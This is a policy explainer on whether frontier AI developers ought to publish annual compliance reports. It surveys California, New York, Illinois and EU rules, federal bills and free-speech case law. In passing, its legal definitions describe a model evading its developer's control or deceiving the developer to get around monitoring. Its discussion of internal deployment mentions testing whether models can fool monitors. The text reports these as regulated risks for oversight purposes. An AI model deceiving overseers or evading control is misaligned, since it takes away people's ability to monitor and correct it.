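# Annual public compliance reports and executive accountability at frontier AI developers

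## What frontier AI developers must already report

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The major ones each publish a safety framework, which describes how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. California made them binding on the largest developers in January 2026, and New York will do so in January 2027 and Illinois in January 2028. The European Union has comparable rules.

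Other industries have long used two devices to check whether companies keep their binding commitments. In an annual compliance report, a company publicly states which duties it met, which it broke, and what it did about the breaches. Executive accountability means that a named person is held responsible for compliance, whether by signing such a report or by facing a personal penalty. American laws on frontier AI so far contain neither, although several existing duties come close to an annual compliance report.

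### Which companies and which risks

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. Its definitions matter outside California because New York and Illinois copied them almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one "core regulatory template".

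SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer that builds on an older model must add the old training to the new. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must publish basic facts with each release and report serious incidents, but the law's fines do not apply to them.

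The risk that these laws address is catastrophic risk, and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
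- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage, and the definition does not cover information that anyone could already find in similar form elsewhere. The definition is also limited to a "single incident", so a model that ran a million unconnected frauds at $2,000 each would cause $2 billion in losses but might never meet the test.

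The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to a comparison of the four regimes updated in July 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it. The Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers can meet their duties, lists four "systemic risks", the Act's term: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The American laws have no category equivalent to harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed it and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

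In the American laws everything hangs on the frontier AI framework. SB 53 obliges a large frontier developer to write one, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, and the mitigations it then applies;
- its use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
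- the risks of internal deployment, meaning the company's own use of its models.

The law lists the subjects a company must cover but lets the company decide what to say about each. *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends this design as a way to gather evidence while the technology moves too fast for detailed rules. Companies choose and disclose their own practices, and public bodies check the claims. As a result, a state can sue a company for breaking a promise but has little power over one that promised little. New York tries to reduce this problem by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

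### What falls due, and who sees it

The duties differ in timing, and they differ even more in audience. Some of the most informative documents go only to a government office.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On release** | Public: model report, with risk summaries from large developers | Public: same as California | Public: same, with machine-readable risk summaries | AI Office: full model report. Public: a summary, only if needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
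| **After an incident** | State emergency office: 15 days | Office in the financial regulator: 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general: 72 hours | AI Office: 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
| **Every three months** | State only: summary of risk assessments of internal use | State only: same | State only: same | No quarterly filing |
| **Yearly** | Framework review. Public: the new text, if it changes materially | Same review. State: ownership and contact statement, every two years | Same review. State: ownership and contact statement. Public, from 2028: audit summary and redacted audit report | Developer's own check that it followed its framework, with no duty to publish |
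| **Start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| **Enforcer** | Attorney general | Attorney general; the office for missing ownership statements | Attorney general; the agency for missing ownership statements | AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

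The public learns most when a developer releases a new model. Every frontier developer must then publish a model report, which California calls a transparency report, with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and "other steps taken to fulfill the requirements" of its framework. Many companies already publish a system card with each new model, and that card satisfies the law if it includes all this information.

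However, developers must publish a report only when they deploy a model, which SB 53 defines as making it available to a third party for use. A model used only inside the company requires no public report, however heavily the company relies on it. It appears only in the quarterly filings. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer choose the alternative schedule, while New York requires the state office to agree to it. All three states exempt these summaries from their public records laws.

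Under the Code of Practice, a signatory must give the AI Office a report before placing a covered model on the EU market. The report must describe the model and its safeguards and justify the judgement that the remaining systemic risk is acceptable. No American statute requires this justification. The report may be published only in summary or not at all.

Incident reporting shows how much depends on definitions. A critical safety incident, in the state laws, is one of four events:

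- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, these clauses would not require the developer to report the theft to California, New York or Illinois. The Code of Practice would require the developer to report it to the AI Office within five days. METR lists the Code's other deadlines as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

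The reporting deadlines also run from different moments. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has enough information to reasonably believe that one has. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer then reports to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. State reports contain only a date and "a short and plain statement" with the reasons the event qualifies. A developer may amend its report later but need not. European signatories must provide updates at least every four weeks while an incident remains open, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Their reports must include a root cause analysis.

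The American fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest firm that counts as a large frontier developer. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, while the European cap under Article 101 of the AI Act would be $600 million. The state caps apply per violation, but none of the three statutes has a rule for counting violations. A court would have to decide whether a month of skipped safety tests is one violation or thirty. New York and Illinois also expressly rule out private lawsuits based on violations of their acts, so only the attorney general can collect the penalty there.

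These powers are new. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January 2026. The AI Office could not enforce the duties it supervises until August 2026, a year after they became binding. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to a Wiley law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act's penalties cannot apply before January 2027.

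### The missing yearly statement

No single document shows whether a developer followed its framework over the past year. The three state laws impose yearly duties, but none of those duties covers that question.

The existing duty closest to an annual compliance report is the framework review. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If it changes nothing, it need not publish anything, not even confirmation that the review took place. The review concerns whether the framework's rules are still the right ones, so a company could carry it out faithfully without checking whether its staff followed them.

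New York and Illinois also require disclosure statements, which identify the developer but contain nothing about its safety practices or compliance. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its major owners, and three contacts for official inquiries. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change. Illinois requires the same information annually from 2027. Both states will publish a list of the developers that have filed, and both can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected.

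From 2028, Illinois will come closest to requiring annual public compliance reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and model reports, and must explain any material deviation, meaning a departure large enough to matter to someone relying on the commitment. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says this obligation has "no analog in California or New York law".

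The audit will result in a yearly public document about compliance, which is most of what an annual compliance report is meant to be. But the developer only summarizes the auditor's findings and never has to state in its own name what it did. The audit also excludes the separate section on incident reporting, so a company that reported an incident three weeks late could still receive a clean result. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so it is unclear when the first summary will appear.

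A developer can violate its own safety framework in California without having to tell anyone. Suppose the framework promises outside testing before any extensive internal use of a new model, and the company skips the testing for six weeks. That is a violation, with a fine of up to $1 million, but it is not a critical safety incident, because nobody died and no model deceived its developer. The quarterly summary covers the risk assessments that the company made, so it would not include the skipped testing. If the model later reaches customers, its model report must describe the extent of outside evaluation, and a careful reader might notice that the dates do not fit. Otherwise the attorney general depends on an employee coming forward. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks when they report a violation. An Illinois auditor would have to describe the lapse, if the auditor found it and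 judged it material.

All three states forbid a large developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That prohibition would give the states some means of enforcing accuracy in any future compliance report. Without a duty to report, however, it also gives companies a reason to say nothing about their compliance, because they can violate it only by making a statement.

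State governments will also produce their own annual reports, which are easy to confuse with developers' reports. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both go to the Legislature and the governor and must be anonymised and aggregated, so a reader may learn how many incidents the state reviewed but should not be able to tell which developers were involved. New York's office starts a similar report in 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029.

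The European Code comes closest in substance to requiring an annual compliance report. Under Measure 1.3, signatories must assess at least every twelve months whether they have adhered to their framework, including any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them. The assessment contains nearly everything an annual compliance report would, but the Code's publication duty covers summaries of the framework and of model reports, not this assessment.

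New York may have the shortest route to requiring a public annual compliance statement. The RAISE Act lets its new office "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency, and its open-ended list of examples includes information after a critical safety incident. The office could arguably require an annual statement under this provision, though a developer could reply that permission to consider a requirement does not clearly include permission to impose one.

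### Bills in Congress

Federal law could supersede these requirements, and three bills were under consideration at the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act included a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

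The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three and the closest to the state model. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with Representative Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. That version would require developers to provide model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with duties that grow with company size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The higher tiers depend on AI-related development spending over the previous 36 months, whereas the states use revenue, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The spending test would cover a company that spends heavily before it sells much. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it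 the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors promised safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency, backed by civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. This would close the gap that state laws leave around models that never reach a customer, at least for what the government itself knows. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

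Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, whose announcement Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the checking.

All three bills focus more on what an evaluator or regulator learns before release than on what the developer tells the public afterwards. A licence application can be far more thorough than a model report and still never be made public. Neither the sponsors' summaries nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues describes a yearly public compliance statement by the developer, an officer's signature or a penalty for an individual. Summaries often omit such clauses, so this is weak evidence that the bills lack them.

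The state statutes impose fines on the developer, and only Illinois requires a signature, that of the lead auditor. California's SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign a yearly compliance statement, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

The White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That deadline is a year before the Illinois requirement begins, so developers may have outside auditors sooner than either Congress or Illinois planned.

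## What an annual compliance report is and whether to require one

In an annual compliance report, a developer states in its own name which safety duties and promises it kept and which it broke, and it is accountable for any false statement. The report covers a fixed past period rather than a single product or event. It must address everything the law required and everything the developer's framework promised, so a list of successes alone does not qualify.

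If a developer skipped its promised outside testing for six weeks, its annual compliance report would quote the promise, give the dates of the lapse, explain how it happened and describe what has changed since. Several other documents cover related subjects.

| Document | What a reader learns | What it covers | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | What the developer promises to do | The future | Developer |
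| **Model report** | What a model is for and how the developer assessed it | One release | Developer |
| **Risk report** | How dangerous the developer's models are, given its safeguards | The present | Developer |
| **Incident report** | What went wrong | One event | Developer |
| **Audit report** | Whether an outsider thinks the developer complied | A past period | Independent auditor |
| **Annual compliance report** | Which duties and promises the developer kept or broke | The past year | Developer |

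A company's compliance record does not always reflect the risk it poses. Finishing a test three days late breaks a promise but probably endangers nobody. If a company's promises are weak, it can keep all of them while its models grow more dangerous.

An audit is also different from a compliance report. The developer writes the report and an auditor assesses it, just as managers prepare a company's accounts and an auditor then gives an opinion on them. From 2028 Illinois will require an audit but not a compliance report.

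### Reports that developers already publish

Several companies publish annual reports that sound like compliance reports. Microsoft has issued a *Responsible AI Transparency Report* since 2024, and Google has issued a yearly progress report on its AI principles since 2019. These reports describe the companies' review processes, tools and selected case studies. Neither lists the company's commitments and states whether it met each one, so a reader would not learn of a missed commitment. Google published its 2025 edition on the same day that it dropped its pledge not to pursue AI for weapons. A compliance report would have listed that pledge as withdrawn.

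G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised a yearly transparency report in its 2025 safety framework. The report counts as a compliance report only if G42 uses it to go through the framework and admit failures.

Under the G7's Hiroshima Process, companies voluntarily answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers, so readers can compare developers. This is the right form for a compliance report, but the questions are mostly about how a company manages risk. A company can answer all of them truthfully without revealing whether it kept its commitments last year.

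Anthropic comes closest to publishing a compliance report. Since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February, the policy has provided for periodic risk reports, with rules on contents, redactions and external review. These reports cover danger, however, and a company could describe the danger accurately without disclosing that it had skipped a test. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, and in April 2026 it announced that it had met two of them. This is a small-scale form of compliance reporting, although it covers goals rather than duties.

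Anthropic went further once, in October 2024, when it revised its policy and disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how to record changes to other evaluations. An entry in an annual compliance report might look much like this disclosure, but Anthropic chose when to make it, what to include and how much detail to give.

### The case for a legal duty

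The argument for requiring these reports has four premises: people outside a company cannot now tell whether it kept its safety promises, a recurring report in a fixed form would let them tell, exposure changes how companies behave, and the benefit justifies the burden.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the first of these fairly directly. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House on subjects such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), the security of model weights and public reporting. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled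 the rest.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Scores were worst for the security of model weights, where the paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The two averages differ because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the detailed table.

A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to report publicly. The study is therefore a poor measure of conduct, but it is good evidence for the premise, because a diligent team that read hundreds of documents more than a year after most companies had signed often could not tell whether they had kept their commitments. High scores could also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, partly because those with no image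 or audio models had nothing to watermark and passed automatically.

Companies' own claims of compliance did not help either. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information with other companies and governments by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave no credit for this because they read the commitment as requiring companies to share more than what was already public. They recommended a standard report that matches specific actions to specific commitments, and pointed to an Anthropic web page that already does this.

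*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on disclosure in general, using 100 indicators: 34 on inputs such as training data and computing power, 30 on the model and its risks, and 36 on distribution and use. The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

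The average was 58 in 2024, but the team then replaced many of the indicators and changed the list of companies, so some of the fall may reflect a harder test. Some of the fall was real, since AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Few of the 100 indicators concern promises, so the index supports the first premise only indirectly, by showing how little information outsiders have to work with.

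Both studies appeared before California's law took effect. They are also not fully independent of each other, because Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on both. He was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which found "systemic opacity" in the industry and made the general case for disclosure with verification. Still, the premise looks right, because since 2026 developers have had to publish more about each new model but have not had to say whether they followed their frameworks.

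The index provides some evidence that companies disclose more when asked to report in a fixed form. For its first edition, in 2023, the team gathered what companies had already made public. For the second, it asked companies to report against the same 100 indicators, and 14 did. Every company in both editions disclosed something new, on 16.6 indicators on average, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Compliance reports may not produce the same gains, because admitting a breach is harder than describing a product. Participation was also voluntary, and in 2025 the team had to compile the information itself for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

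Vague promises are a harder problem because a report cannot show whether a company kept them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. A developer that promised to consider a pause can truthfully report that it considered one. The second premise therefore holds for specific promises but not for most discretionary ones, though readers who see many empty commitments marked "kept" can still learn that the framework requires little.

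The premise that public exposure changes companies' conduct rests on experience in other industries, where results have been mixed. Few companies would bear the burden of reporting. Signatories of the European Code of Practice must already assess each year whether they followed their frameworks, so they would mainly need to add publication. The larger burden is probably legal, since a company that admits a breach gives the attorney general evidence against it. But getting companies to disclose breaches is also part of the benefit. Under the state laws' ban on false compliance statements, their safest course is now to say nothing, and a duty to report would remove that option.

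No developer has had to produce such a report yet, so nobody can give a firm figure for its cost. The case for requiring one seems good only where promises are specific.

### Timing, boilerplate and weaker promises

Developers release new models every few months, so an annual report would come too late to serve as a warning. If a developer skips a test in January 2027 and reports on that year in spring 2028, readers learn of the lapse more than a year later, perhaps after the model has left the market. Warnings have to come from incident reports and model reports, and a legislature could add a short deadline for disclosing serious breaches.

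A yearly report can show a pattern. One late test may be an accident, but four in a year suggest that the company does not staff its testing properly. The report also lets readers compare a company's conduct with the rules that applied at the time, which is hard when the rules change during the year. Anthropic's policy, for example, went from version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July. Anyone checking in December whether the company had followed its policy would first have to work out which version was in force each week.

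Another worry is that reports will decay into boilerplate as lawyers reuse wording each year that has caused no trouble. AI companies already write this way about their commitments. Wang and colleagues quote one assurance, given without proof, that begins "we're prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards". A fixed form makes this harder because it can require specifics, such as the date of each external test, where an essay would allow "We take external testing seriously". This is only a partial fix, since "no material deviations" is boilerplate too, and readers can't tell a false entry from a true one until someone checks it.

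The objection that developers will promise less is harder to answer. A company with forty specific commitments is more likely to report a breach than one with five commitments too vague to breach. If the public and the attorney general judge safety by breaches, a sensible legal department will advise making fewer commitments, and the most careful developers would have the most to cut.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy may be a weaker example than it first appears. Earlier versions required the company to have safeguards in place that matched its models' rising capabilities before going further. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post on the day of the change, that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. Karnofsky also noted that the policy had always let Anthropic revise it, and had included a specific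 warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's stated reason was that it might be impossible to meet the higher safeguard levels alone, according to an unofficial summary of its announcement, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that robust protection of model weights against state-level attackers was "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with the roadmap, whose goals Anthropic grades in public.

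Anthropic's policy revision does not show that reporting duties weaken promises, because no law required the company to publish a yearly account of its compliance. The timing leaves some room for suspicion, because California had made frameworks enforceable less than eight weeks earlier, and a promise that a company doubts it can keep is riskier once a state can sue over it. But Anthropic's stated worry about RAND's finding, if sincere, would have been reason to revise the policy anyway. Anthropic also increased its reporting as it loosened its commitments, whereas the objection assumes that developers will try to have less to report.

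GovAI, an AI governance research group, narrowly sided with Anthropic in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow. GovAI also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding similar safeguards.

Developers were already weakening their promises. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had made frameworks less specific or less strict without clear justification. Without a log of changes, an outsider could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. California now makes large developers justify material changes when they publish them. If the annual report also had to list every commitment withdrawn or softened during the year, a company could still promise less, but it would have to disclose that it had. To prevent companies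 from promising less, a legislature would have to set minimum commitments.

### Compelled reports and free speech

In the United States, a developer could also challenge the reporting duty in court. The First Amendment limits laws that force companies to speak as well as laws that silence them, and how strictly courts review such a law depends on the kind of speech. For most compelled speech, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. For commercial speech, which is roughly speech connected with a business transaction, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial state interest.

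The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under that test, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome. Much of the later litigation is about what the quoted phrase covers.

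In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down part of a rule on minerals that fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule required companies to trace certain minerals and, in some cases, state publicly that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". In 2015 the court held that companies could not be required to make that statement. The judges ruled that *Zauderer* covers advertising and product labels, not reports of this kind. They also found the phrase controversial because it implied moral responsibility for a war, and in an earlier opinion had written that it made a company "confess blood on its hands". They left in place the duty to investigate and file a report.

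The second important case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated each. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in California, found those provisions probably unconstitutional. The judges applied strict scrutiny because they thought the provisions compelled companies to take positions on contested political questions. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

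Since then, the Ninth Circuit has been more favorable to factual reporting requirements. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it treated Oregon's requirement that drug makers report on prices as a regulation of commercial speech. Its 9 November 2026 ruling on California's climate disclosure laws is even more useful because the judges considered several kinds of disclosure together and reached different results.

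One of those laws, SB 253, requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gases from their own operations (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2) and from their suppliers and customers (Scope 3). It covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The other, SB 261, requires companies to describe their financial risks from climate change. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argued that both laws compelled speech and that even the emissions figures were neither purely factual nor uncontroversial.

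According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead. It called these figures commercial speech, comparable to "product warnings in capital markets", and applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer*'s easier test was available. The judges stressed that no company had to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy. They also credited studies that found emissions reductions of about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting. They rejected the argument that California should have covered only publicly traded companies, which matters for AI because some leading developers have been privately held.

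The court held that the Scope 3 requirement and SB 261 probably fail. Scope 3 figures describe other people's conduct, and companies would often have to estimate them. SB 261 requires companies to predict future laws and lawsuits and to judge how climate change should shape their business. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that, in the court's view, this forces companies to express value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject.

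An annual compliance report could fall on either side of this line, depending on how a legislature drafts it:

- "We promised outside testing before internal use, and the testing began six weeks late" is a historical fact about the company's own operations, much like a Scope 1 figure.
- "The remaining risk from our models is acceptable" is a prediction mixed with a value judgement, like the contents of SB 261.
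- An account of what customers did with a model would resemble Scope 3.

Even deciding what is "material" takes some judgement, although companies routinely make that judgement in financial reports. Requiring a developer to state that it had acted irresponsibly would raise the same problem as the conflict minerals case, but requiring a plain list of dates, tests and departures from the company's published text probably would not.

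After the climate ruling, a district court must decide whether Scope 3 is severable, meaning whether the rest of SB 253 can remain in force without it. If not, the emissions reporting that the appeals court found acceptable could be struck down too. A legislature that wants both a record of compliance and an opinion on risk would be wise to put them in separate provisions and state that either can stand alone. California also lost one of its arguments because it had not shown that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead people. A state defending an AI law on the same ground would need stronger evidence than a few disputed claims about the White House commitments.

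The November decision addressed only whether to block the laws while the case continues, and either side could ask for a rehearing. Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois.

A pending case over California's AB 2013 is closer to the subject. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law during the suit, but that ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional (Loring, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the Ninth Circuit to apply a relaxed standard to laws that make accurate information about commercial products public. The court heard xAI's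 appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

If xAI wins on free speech, a compliance report will be harder to defend, since a summary of training data is about as factual as a disclosure can be. A win for California would help, but perhaps less than it seems, because AB 2013 covers products people can use, while a compliance report would also cover models a developer keeps for itself. The state would have to persuade a court that information about a model nobody can buy is still commercial speech, probably by arguing that investors and customers have a stake in how the company handles the model.

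## What the report should disclose and what it may withhold

Most readers need a plain factual record, which is also the safest kind of report from a free-speech challenge. No law sets out the full contents of such a report, but statutes, company documents and research already cover parts of it. The most detailed work concerns internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of questions that developers should answer. A complete report would need ten entries.

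| Entry | Who would use it most | Closest existing rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Status of every binding commitment** | Attorneys general, journalists | Standard report proposed by Wang and colleagues; yearly self-assessment under the EU Code |
| **Material deviations, with cause and correction** | Attorneys general, auditors | EU Code's self-assessment; Illinois audit |
| **Models covered, including internal ones** | Regulators, safety researchers | Charnock and colleagues; the states' confidential quarterly summaries |
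| **Risk results against thresholds** | Researchers, large customers | Model reports under state law |
| **Incidents and delays** | Emergency agencies, organisations that a model harmed | State and EU incident reports |
| **Security** | National security agencies, customers | Framework duties under SB 53 |
| **Changes to the framework** | Legislators, other developers | California's duty to justify material changes |
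| **Safety staff and computing power** | Boards, job applicants | Occasional company pledges |
| **Outside evaluators** | Insurers, customers | Model reports under state law |
| **Concerns raised by staff** | Boards, legislators | Internal reporting channels under SB 53 |

### Promises kept, broken and changed

The status entry should have one row for each commitment and quote the wording in force at the time. The labels "kept" and "broken" don't cover the many commitments that are conditional, such as a promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability. If the condition was never met, the developer should write "not triggered" and give its evidence, because counting the commitment as kept would inflate the total. Where the wording can be read in more than one way, the developer should also state which reading it used.

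A developer could make its record look better by choosing how to divide its framework into commitments. It has less room to do this if it numbers the commitments in the framework itself, before it knows which ones it will miss.

For each material deviation, the report should give the dates, the models involved, the cause and the correction. "Human error" is a poor account of the cause because it doesn't explain why nobody caught the error. Developers have an interest in calling their own lapses immaterial. An easy remedy is to require a one-line entry for every deviation and a full account only of the material ones, so that readers can at least see what the company considered minor.

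Anthropic has already published a disclosure of this kind, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company judged it very unlikely that the missing filters had raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But its first risk report, in February 2026, had not considered these contractor platforms. Anthropic later revised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and added that other, similar problems had become more likely. An annual compliance report needs a place for such corrections, since some of the worst lapses will come to light after that year's report is published.

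The log of framework changes should show the old and new wording side by side, with the date, the reason and whether the change weakened a commitment. A company could rewrite a promise shortly before breaking it, or call a weakened commitment a clarification. Judging each action by the version in force on that day addresses backdating, but a company could still weaken a promise on Monday and rely on the new text on Tuesday. The log therefore needs dates precise enough to show the sequence.

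### Models, internal use and test results

The report should name every frontier model that the developer trained or used during the year, released or not. How the law defines internal deployment affects what the developer must report. Some researchers count a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. Charnock and colleagues look at the work a model does inside the company: AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models, or maintaining core infrastructure. Under the narrower definition, a developer could release a model to the public and then stop reporting how it used the same model to build the next one.

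The paper's questions are fairly concrete. Do models work for seconds, hours or days without a human steering them? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review? Has the developer tried to make its models fool its own monitors? Which uses does it prohibit, and roughly how many employees have access? Answers would help an outsider estimate how much damage a faulty model could do before anyone noticed. They would also help the developer if, as Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in work the paper cites, better reporting improves risk decisions inside companies as well as in government.

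Companies already volunteer a little of this information. Anthropic has said that it used its Mythos model widely inside the company late in the model's development, and OpenAI has said that researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug a training run. Readers cannot tell from either statement how much human checking took place.

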